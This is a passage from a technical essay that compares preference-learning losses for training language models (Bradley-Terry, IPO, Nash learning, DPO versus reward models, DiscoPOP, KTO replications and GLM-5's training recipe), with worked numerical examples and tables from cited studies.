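The choice of theory matters too. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition to predict choices between gambles. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no behavioural theory came 16th. The researchers later fitted several theories to 182 problems and tested them on 48 others. They also added each theory's predictions to the inputs of a random forest, a standard learning method that combines many decision trees.

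| Theory | Error on its own | Error as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with random choice errors | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without them | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |

Prospect theory had about twice the error of BEAST, even though the theory was designed for choices like these, where the risks are stated. BEAST also had the advantage of training on other types of choices. Prospect theory would therefore not be the first choice for giving a learner a human starting point on gambles, and nobody knows which theory would be best for text.

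Later work in this line of research suggests that theory can remain useful even when data are plentiful. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, including Bourgin and Peterson, combined BEAST with gradient boosting, a method that builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. On two large data sets, the combination predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data, and it also generalized well to new experimental settings. BEAST had lost to a network in the earlier crossover, when it had to predict choices alone, but it was still useful as an input that the learner could use or ignore.

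### Preferences that one score can't represent

In post-training, the most common strong assumption about people comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a single reward. This rules out cyclic preferences, but raters can collectively have them even when each one is consistent. For example, three equal groups of raters might rank three answers to a prompt, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters would then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

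Under Bradley-Terry, a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would then add up to 2.08, but they must sum to 0 because the cycle ends at the answer where it started. The model fits best when it gives all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. Its squared error is then $(2/3 - 1/2)^2$, or about 0.028, and more data doesn't reduce it.

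A model could instead store a separate probability for each pair. With three answers, this takes 3 parameters instead of 2, and the earlier formula gives a crossover of roughly 8 comparisons, since a single vote has a variance of about 0.22. With 100 answers, it takes 4,950 parameters instead of 99, and the crossover rises to nearly 39,000 comparisons for one prompt if the average misfit is the same. Neural networks need fewer comparisons because they can generalize across answers and prompts, but they still need more data without the single score.

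Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), avoid converting votes into Bradley-Terry rewards. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), works on the same margin $m$ between log-ratios as DPO, and minimizes

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference model. With $\tau$ at 0.1, each vote pulls the margin towards 5 in favour of its own side. If 60 percent of raters prefer the first answer, the best margin is $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1$, and if everyone does, it is 5. DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 would aim for a margin of 4.1 in the first case and an infinite one in the second. IPO thus keeps the policy near the reference model even when the votes are unanimous. But it in effect scores each output by how often it beats outputs from a fixed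 source, so in a cycle the winner depends on which answers that source happens to supply.

Game-based methods remove this dependence. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues train a general preference model, which reads two outputs together and estimates the chance that raters prefer the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Leaving out the penalty for distance from the reference model, this policy is

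$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\Pr\big(y \succ y' \mid y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'\big)$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. In the cycle above, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

Bradley-Terry and the game can lead to very different policies when preferences form an uneven cycle. Suppose A beats B in 90 percent of comparisons, B beats C in 60 percent and C beats A in 60 percent. Bradley-Terry gives A, C and B rewards of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42, so a policy that only maximizes reward always answers A, even though most people prefer C to A. The game's solution is to answer C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each. This mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against each of the three answers.

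The mixture may not be what a user wants, since one user in six gets B, which loses heavily to A. If the cycle comes from groups with different tastes, finding out which group the user belongs to would be more helpful, and the Bradley-Terry model might describe each group's preferences well enough.

Game-based methods also need more computation. A reward model can score eight outputs in eight evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 28. Training can also cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues counter this by having the policy compete with a blend of itself and the reference model. Swamy, Dann and colleagues, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), use a single policy that plays against itself. They sample several outputs, compare each with the others and use its share of wins as its reward. They tested this method on simulated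 control tasks, including some with cyclical or noisy preferences, so whether it works for language models needs separate evidence.

Neither a general preference model nor a game separates what raters want from their mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies.

### Reward models and direct methods

A developer who keeps Bradley-Terry must still choose between training a reward model first and training the policy directly with DPO. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which gives the better policy when data are unlimited but the models may be unable to represent the truth.

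| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | Reward model first at least as good | Depends on the models |

When the reward model is good and the policy is limited, two-stage training finds the best policy available, while DPO may not, even with fresh samples. When the reward model is poor and the policy is capable, DPO avoids the damage the reward model would do. Shi and colleagues note that developers have often used reward models much smaller than their policies, such as a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy. That would favour DPO, provided the smaller model is too simple to represent people's preferences.

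With limited data, the two methods can differ even if both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the true reward. From $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. Fitting a reward model that uses only a few features can reduce the error to the order of $k \log d / n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.1 for DPO and 0.0009 for the reward model, ignoring constant factors.

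The reward model's advantage comes from assuming that people care about only a few things. DPO can't use this assumption as easily because it expresses the reward through the policy's probabilities, and a simple reward may be complicated in that form. This fits Swamy and colleagues' view that a rule for checking outputs is often simpler than the policy it produces.

But finding the best small set of features is hard. For an easier method, which penalizes the total size of the coefficients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or 0.03 in the example. This bound shrinks more slowly than $d/n$, so here too the assumption has no proven benefit for the reward model beyond a certain amount of data, about 1.1 million comparisons.

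*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim for reward models. It states that if a share $\gamma$ of the labels is random, DPO's error grows in proportion to $\gamma$, while the error of two-stage training with a large enough reward model grows only with $\gamma^2$. With 8 percent random labels, the errors would be 0.08 and about 0.006, up to constants. This claim needs caution because a reward model trained on the same labels with the same Bradley-Terry formula would learn the same distorted gaps, and greater capacity would only help it fit them more closely. The result therefore depends on some further way of removing the distortion, and Shi and colleagues' comparison is more reliable evidence.

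### Losses found by search

Instead of deriving a loss from psychology, developers can let a computer search for one. Lu, Holt and colleagues did this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). They showed a language model several known losses with their test results and asked for new ones, which they then used to train models and added to the list with their scores. One of the best losses, DiscoPOP, improved on DPO in a chat evaluation that had played no part in the search. With $m$ now standing for $\beta$ times the margin, it is

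$$(1-s)\,\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big) + s\,e^{-m}, \qquad s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{0.05}\right)$$

This loss is DPO's for clearly negative margins and an exponential for clearly positive ones. Around zero it switches between the two, which creates a bump. The loss rises from 0.79 at a margin of −0.12 to 0.85 at zero and 0.88 at 0.07, then falls again. A pair starts at a margin of zero, where the loss is still rising, so training at first raises the probability of the *rejected* answer relative to the preferred one.

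The resulting curve is human-like in some respects. Moving from a margin of 0 to −2 raises the loss 1.8 times as much as moving from 0 to 2 lowers it, a ratio not far from Brown and colleagues' average for human loss aversion. Sensitivity diminishes for large gains but not for large losses, where the curve is the same as DPO's. KTO's tests had suggested that diminishing sensitivity to large losses was the most useful human feature. The bump also breaks the rule that value must never fall as an output improves, so DiscoPOP doesn't qualify as a human-aware loss. The search began with human-designed losses, including DPO's loss-averse curve, so DiscoPOP may have inherited its human-like features from them.

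Peterson and colleagues also found their curves by automated search, but they were looking for curves that predict human choices, while DiscoPOP's search was for a loss that trains a good model. Their curves showed diminishing sensitivity and an asymmetry between gains and losses. DiscoPOP's curve partly resembled human preferences and was partly strange. Two searches are not much evidence, but they suggest that the best description of people and the best loss for training need not have the same shape.

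### The Bitter Lesson and the supply of judgments

The best-known general argument against building human knowledge into AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones. On this view, building prospect theory into a loss function is the kind of shortcut that helps for a few years and then gets in the way.

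Part of the argument also applies to post-training. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, a developer can use more computing power to generate and label more attempts, almost without limit. The number of examples can then pass any crossover point, after which an assumption about human perception offers little benefit.

In the formula for squared error, $n$ counts judgments, and people don't make judgments faster when chips improve. If the number of judgments a developer can afford remains below the crossover, a restricted model stays better however much computing power becomes available. Developers can use AI judges to produce more labels, but the difference between an AI judge's preferences and people's is a misfit that more of its labels won't reduce.

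Every loss also makes assumptions, so a developer can't follow the lesson by removing them all. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, IPO assumes that a squared distance is the right penalty, and a KL penalty assumes that the reference model is worth staying close to. A developer who removes the human value curve has to replace it with another. Sutton's argument applies better to assumptions that limit what a system can learn than to those that only affect how fast it learns. Humanline may even fit his advice, because its flexibility about where data comes from saves computation that a developer could use for a larger model or more training.

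### A human starting point that data can override

The gambling studies suggest a compromise in which an assumption about people serves as a starting point. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested this approach on how people learn concepts. They first trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model, which starts with assumptions about which rules people are likely to consider and updates the probability of each rule with each example. They then trained the network on human answers and stopped when its predictions for a separate set of answers no longer improved.

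One of their four tasks was a number game. People see a few numbers from 1 to 100 that a hidden program has produced and say which others it might produce. The Bayesian model has 5,084 possible rules, such as "multiples of 10" or "numbers between 50 and 60". Lake and colleagues had human answers for 255 sets of numbers and used 178 of those sets for training. For 51 unseen sets, the table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual shares of people who said yes to a number, and the typical error in the predictions.

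| Model | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with adjustable rule probabilities | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with rule contents adjustable too | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| Network trained on human answers only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model, then on human answers | 0.81 | 0.153 |

After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives the rule "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but most people don't think of it or don't find it convincing. The two-stage network learned this from the human answers, and also learned to give more weight to simple patterns such as even numbers or a shared last digit. It did best in the other three tasks as well.

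Making a human-like loss adjustable may do little if its basic form stays fixed, as the middle rows of the table suggest. Freeing 5,085 numbers in the Bayesian model barely improved it, because the rules remained fixed. Most of the improvement came from freeing about 519,000 numbers, including what each rule predicts. Similarly, tuning KTO's two multipliers can't help much if the problem is the shape of the curve.

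Researchers have also applied this approach to gambles described in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes models trained first on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST and then on human choices between such gambles. These models predict people's choices, but a policy has to write answers that people like.

For a single constant, the arithmetic of overriding is simple. Suppose a developer starts from Brown and colleagues' mean loss aversion of 1.955, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.5, and can measure it from individual judgments that each have an error of 5. If the judgments average 1.2, the combined estimate is

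$$\frac{1.955/0.5^2 + 1.2\,n/5^2}{1/0.5^2 + n/5^2}$$

This gives 1.58 after 100 judgments, 1.27 after 1,000 and 1.21 after 10,000. The human figure matters while evidence is scarce, but its influence shrinks as judgments accumulate. A developer who is less sure that findings about money apply to text can start with a larger uncertainty, which will make that influence shrink sooner.

KTO's two multipliers can't be learned along with the model's parameters, because the easiest way to lower the loss would be to set both multipliers to zero. The developer has to choose them by training several models with different values and comparing the models on judgments held back from training, starting near the human value and moving away when the results justify it. That takes more computation but few extra labels. With a feedback model, the developer can learn the constant from the judgments themselves,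 but only with further assumptions like those Shah and colleagues needed to tell biases from preferences.

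## Whether the gains hold for other models, tasks and people

Other researchers have since tried KTO on newer models and different kinds of data. A loss that works because it resembles human perception should help across many models and tasks. If its advantage depends on the starting model, the data or the settings, those factors are more likely to explain it than the resemblance to human perception.

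### KTO and DPO on newer models

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines how well preferences learned in one setting carry over to another. It compares five methods, including DPO, KTO and GRPO, on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In one test, the models learned from people's preferences between summaries of informal Reddit posts and then summarized news articles. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each summary was better than a human-written one. The table shows how often the Llama model's news summaries were judged better.

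| Data for SFT | Data for preference training | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 38.3% | 51.1% | 58.8% |
| Reddit and news | Reddit | 68.5% | 55.4% | 60.7% |
| News | Reddit | 56.8% | 56.4% | 63.1% |
| Synthetic news summaries | Synthetic news summaries | 78.5% | 83.0% | 80.2% |

KTO beat DPO by 13 points when all the training data came from Reddit, but lost by 13 points when SFT also included news. In the last row, a larger model wrote the preferred summaries, and the original ones were the rejected answers. SFT alone on the larger model's summaries scored 83.4, slightly more than any preference method. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a developer adapts a model to new material often matters more than the loss function, although synthetic data made the outputs less varied.

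The order was different on Reddit posts. After training only on Reddit data, the Llama model won 85.2 percent of comparisons when trained with DPO, 81.1 percent with KTO and 62.6 percent with GRPO. On news, its win rate fell by 47 points with DPO, 30 with KTO and only 4 with GRPO. KTO therefore carried over better than DPO, but GRPO, the online method, carried over best.

The study partly confirms an earlier claim that KTO does not need SFT. On Reddit posts, KTO scored 79.0 without SFT, 2 points less than with it. But on news it scored 41.0 without SFT, while DPO scored 58.1. SFT had an even larger effect on KTO in a safety test, where the Llama model learned from examples about cybercrime and then answered prompts about violence and physical harm. An automatic filter classified 70.5 percent of its answers as safe after KTO alone, but only 35.5 percent after SFT on the cybercrime data followed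 by KTO.

KTO did worse on an older set of models. In 2024, the developers of SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model, released models they had trained with many different losses on pairs from UltraFeedback. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) retested them. KTO scored lower than DPO on four of five measures for one starting model and on all five for the other. SimPO beat KTO in nine of the ten comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues had used the same dataset for their Zephyr experiment, but there KTO was well ahead of DPO on mathematics, reasoning and AlpacaEval, so the dataset alone doesn't determine which loss performs better.

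Tuning is one possible reason for the disagreement. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that KTO and SimPO have additional settings to adjust, which gives them an advantage over simpler losses. Its own method, EXPO, has only one such setting and still did best on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The paper also argues that KTO doesn't exactly minimize its own loss, because each training step treats the reference point as fixed, and that this could in principle prevent training from settling. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) adjusted each method's own settings in a study of emotional-support conversations. DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO (another loss without a reference model) all worked, and some of the others did better than DPO.

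Chance is another possible reason. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO, including KTO, on school mathematics and found that the ranking of post-training methods changes with model size. If none of 19 alternatives differed from DPO and the tests were independent, comparing each with DPO at the usual 5 percent threshold would still give a 62 percent chance of at least one false success. The researchers therefore required much stronger evidence for each alternative. They also found that a software fault had made supposedly independent training runs identical. After they fixed it, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model.

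With that much variation, two methods trained once each could easily differ by 5 points by chance. KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K in the original experiment is well beyond that, if its training was similarly stable. The 4-point loss from fixing the reference point at zero could be chance, so it is weaker evidence that KTO needs a moving reference point than it appears.

### Unpaired, unbalanced and noisy labels

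Practical advice about KTO usually concerns the form of the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, for data in which 90 percent of the labels are of one kind, and for quick experiments with noisy labels. The first recommendation needs little evidence, because DPO needs pairs of responses, but the one about noise is harder to justify.

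Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, compared KTO with SFT on three models, using naturally unpaired data. They had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions with and without a written chain of reasoning. They labelled the reasoning good if only the answer with it was right, and bad if only the answer without it was right. This gave 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a general knowledge test (NQ-Open) and a science test (SciQ).

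| Model and test | Before training | SFT | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 34.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 67.1 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 29.9 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 68.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, general | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, science | 13.6 | 36.1 | 28.5 |

KTO beat SFT by about 1 point on Qwen3-8B, a difference that could be due to chance. On Qwen3-4B, both methods made the model slightly worse. On the DeepSeek model, both helped a great deal, but SFT helped much more. The training examples came from Qwen3-8B, so the other two models were trained on another model's outputs. A weak model may benefit more from imitating a stronger model's good answers than from learning to tell good answers from bad ones.

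Wang and colleagues also modified KTO to give more weight to reasoning steps that are typical of the good or the bad examples. All three models gave more correct answers with the modified version than with plain KTO, on these two tests and a third, SimpleQA. Both versions used the same value function, so the improvement came from better information about which parts of an answer mattered.

KTO tolerates noisy labels only for outputs far from the reference point. No outputs are far from it when training starts, so a wrong label has as much weight as a right one. The wrong label loses weight only if other examples move the policy in the opposite direction, which they can't do if most of the data contains the same mistake.

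*PLC-DPO* (2026) makes a related objection to KTO, SimPO and similar methods. They change how a model learns from labels but take the labels as given, even where a preference should be reversed or treated as a tie. KTO can ignore a wrong label but can't correct it.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that when comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a very large $\beta$ to keep the policy from learning the errors, which also prevents it from improving much on the SFT model. The paper instead uses the comparisons to improve the examples for SFT. KTO is therefore only one of several alternatives when labels are poor, and a developer who can afford to check some of the labels may gain more from that than from a new loss.

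### Clipping added to KTO

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) tests clipping, one part of humanline, without a theory of how people perceive probability. It adds clipping to KTO and calls the result PKTO. The experiments used models of 125 million to 1 billion parameters and measured how often each model identified the preferred answer in a pair. On the Orca dataset, plain KTO was right 69 percent of the time with the smallest model and 65 percent with a larger one. PKTO reached 80 percent with a 355-million-parameter model.

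Turning off clipping reduced accuracy to about 48 percent, slightly worse than guessing, and raised the KL divergence from the reference model to about 61. A very wide clipping range also lowered accuracy. The paper attributes the benefit of clipping to a trust region, a zone around the reference model where the training data remain a reliable guide.

The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that offline KTO benefits from limits on the probability ratio, and it has an ordinary explanation. But the evidence is modest, because the models were tiny by current standards and plain KTO ran with both multipliers at 1. Tang and colleagues had also found that a model's accuracy at identifying the better answer has little to do with how well it writes.

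### What GLM-5 did

According to Chicago Booth, Ethayarajh said that GLM-5 combined online and humanline training by learning from outputs of a slightly older version of the model. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes training on slightly old data in one stage. But it cites neither the humanline paper nor the KTO paper, and the developers give speed and stability as the reasons for their choices.

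GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time. After SFT, it went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for multi-step tasks with tools, such as repairing software, and then for general conversation.

In the reasoning stage, the developers used GRPO without a KL penalty and clipped probability ratios to between 0.8 and 1.28. They trained entirely on fresh outputs, so the ratios started at 1 and clipping had little effect. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so the developers also excluded from training any token whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2.

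The stage for long tasks is the one that resembles humanline. Some processors generate attempts continuously while others train the model and send them new weights after a fixed number of updates. A single long attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and $A$ its advantage. The developers maximize the average of

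$$f(r)\,A\,\log \pi_\theta, \qquad f(r) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_\ell < r < 1+\varepsilon_h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They also discard an attempt if its oldest part is too many versions behind the current model. The report doesn't give this cutoff or the clipping limits for this stage.

Ethayarajh has a point that the two methods are similar. If $f(r)$ acts as a fixed weight, as is usual in such formulas, a token within the limits has an effect proportional to $rA$, and a token outside them has none. Humanline's early clipping does the same, so neither method updates on a good token that has become much less likely, whereas ordinary PPO would raise its probability again.

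But GLM-5's developers compare their rule to IcePop, a method from September 2025 that deals with the mismatch between generation and training software. Their ratio also has a different purpose from humanline's. It divides by the probability the model gave the token when generating it, so it corrects for the age of the data. In offline humanline training, the reference model need not have written the text. GLM-5 shows that a very large model can learn from its own slightly outdated attempts, but not that it would learn as well from text from other sources.

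### Human judgment elsewhere in the recipe

Human preferences enter GLM-5's training more directly. For general conversation, the developers combined fixed rules, trained reward models and language models acting as judges. They also included answers by human experts as good examples to learn from, because training only on model-written answers tends to make a model wordy and formulaic.

The final stage has a loss that looks quite unlike human perception. GLM-5 learns from earlier versions of itself, each the product of one training stage, to recover skills that later stages weakened. The advantage of each token is

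$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.1, the advantage is 1.39. With the probabilities reversed, it is −1.39. The advantage is linear in the log-ratio, so it has neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. KTO did badly with a linear function because the loss could fall without limit. Here, the average advantage over the policy's own outputs can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 when the policy matches the teacher. A well-chosen target can therefore provide the limit that a flattening curve would otherwise provide. The developers take this method from earlier reports, including those on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

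The recipe produced a strong model. In January 2026, GLM-5 solved 42.1 percent of the tasks in SWE-rebench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 43.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. So a developer can train a competitive model without consulting prospect theory. But this is only one developer's recipe, and the result doesn't show whether a humanline variant would have made GLM-5 better or cheaper.

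Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition of a human-aware loss includes PPO-style clipping, so supporters could reply that GLM-5 already uses one. But the definition is so broad that the popularity of clipping is poor evidence for the psychological explanation.

### Tasks that a program can check

Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may help even in mathematics because models reason in language, a human abstraction. The simpler explanation is that humanline makes training more stable on any task. Both explanations fit the existing mathematics results, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

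Some of that evidence comes from failures unrelated to perception. GLM-5 saves computation by attending only to the most relevant earlier tokens. During reinforcement learning, some fast methods of selecting those tokens gave slightly different results each time, and performance fell drastically within a few steps. A slower method that always selected the same tokens solved the problem. Small numerical inconsistencies can evidently make training on checkable tasks break down, and a rule that ignores tokens with unusual ratios could help by limiting the effect of those inconsistencies.

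Tolerance of old data also appears in purely practical work. *Part II* (2025), on a training system called ROLL Flash, limits how many versions the current policy may be ahead of the one that began an answer. It reports that generating and training at the same time can increase speed without making the model worse. Its tasks include mathematics, code and tool use.

PPO's designers tested clipping on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, before PPO was used to train language models. Clipping helped in those tasks, which involve no language. This favours the stability explanation, at least for the part of humanline that PPO already had.

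The loss is also calculated from probability ratios and rewards, not directly from the meaning of a text. The same values would produce the same update if the tokens stood for chess moves. Language could still matter indirectly, for example if word probabilities typically follow a pattern that suits a human-like distortion. But then researchers should be able to find that pattern and show that other kinds of data lack it.

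If human perception of probability mattered for correctness, it would presumably apply to the model's chance of success. With Tversky and Kahneman's median constant for gains, raising that chance from 1 to 2 percent feels about five times as large as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. A loss based on this would put the most weight on the hardest problems and those the model almost always solves. Humanline instead limits the probability ratios of individual tokens, however hard the problem is.

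Researchers could test Liu and colleagues' suggestion directly by applying humanline to a task without language, such as controlling a simulated robot, with data of the same age as in the mathematics runs. If the method helped as much there, language would not be needed to explain the gains. If it helped only with language, their suggestion would be much more plausible. Code would be a less useful test because programming languages are also human inventions.

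### One loss for many people

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that every person has a unique value function and weighting function, but their method uses one clipping range for everyone, and KTO uses one pair of multipliers.

Personalizing $\gamma$, the constant that controls how people distort probabilities, would be difficult in the current method. For humanline clipping, someone would have to work out how the constant should change the limits. In humanline sampling, using a person's own $\gamma$ on both sides would only change how many tokens training drops at random. If both upper limits are 4, training would keep 25 percent of the tokens for a person with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and 11 percent for a person with a $\gamma$ of 0.8.

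Loss aversion is easier to personalize in principle, but estimating it takes data from each person. Suppose people's true coefficients vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a single judgment measures a person's coefficient with an error of 5. Using the population average for everyone gives an expected squared error of 1. An estimate from $n$ of the person's own judgments has an error of $25/n$, so it becomes better than the average only after 25 judgments. Combining the two is better than either and gives

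$$\frac{1}{1 + n/25}$$

The error is 0.5 after 25 judgments and 0.2 after 100. Reaching 0.2 for each of a million users would take 100 million judgments, far more than most developers could commission. They could use ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead, but these reflect both a person's loss aversion and what they like, and a developer can't separate the two without further assumptions.

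If everyone still shares one policy, a loss function fitted to each person would also give the most loss-averse people the most influence over what the model avoids. Suppose 70 people approve of an answer and 30 disapprove, and KTO gives each approval a weight of 1. If each disapproval has a weight of 2.25, the median human coefficient, the totals are 70 for and 67.5 against, so training makes the answer more likely. If those 30 people are unusually loss averse, with a coefficient of 3, the total against is 90 and training makes the answer less likely.

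Even with a single coefficient of 2.25, any group larger than 31 percent can block an answer. That may be sensible for dangerous advice, but it is strange for questions of taste. Both this rule and the majority rule that KTO follows by default give everyone the same answer.

Disagreement is common enough for this to matter. To check their automatic judge, Karouzos and colleagues asked three people to compare answers to 60 questions in each of two subjects. The annotators agreed with each other 69 to 77 percent of the time. If every question split people in the same proportion, those rates would imply majorities of 81 to 87 percent. A policy that always gives the majority's answer would then disappoint between one in eight and one in five users. The split varies across real questions, so some majorities must be narrower.

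The same study includes a small test of whether preferences transfer between communities. The models learned from preferences on a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from one about cooking. Before this training, the automatic judge preferred Llama's cooking answers to the community's favoured answers 61.4 percent of the time. After SFT and preference training on the engineering data, the figure was 62.0 percent with DPO and 59.0 percent with KTO. For OLMo, it was 57.3 percent before training, 56.7 percent with DPO and 58.6 percent with KTO. Neither DPO nor KTO helped much in the new community. The test can't show whether engineers and cooks perceive answers differently, because the subject changed along with the people and an automatic judge scored the answers for both forums.

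Training a separate model for each group lets the answers differ between groups, but leaves less data for each model. The noise term in the earlier formula for squared error is $\sigma^2 p/n$. Suppose the noise variance is 1, each model has 20 parameters and the developer has 10,000 ratings split equally among five groups. A shared model has a noise error of 0.002, while each separate model has 0.01. Separate models are worthwhile only if ignoring the differences between groups adds more than 0.008 to the squared error, so the groups must typically differ from the shared average by more than about 0.09 rating points. With only 1,000 ratings, the threshold would be about 0.28 points.

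Most groups probably have much in common, so a developer can save data by training a shared model first and then adjusting it for each group. The adjustment could change which answers the model tends to give while keeping the same loss function. For many users this would matter more than a personal estimate of loss aversion, since two people with the same loss aversion may still want very different answers.
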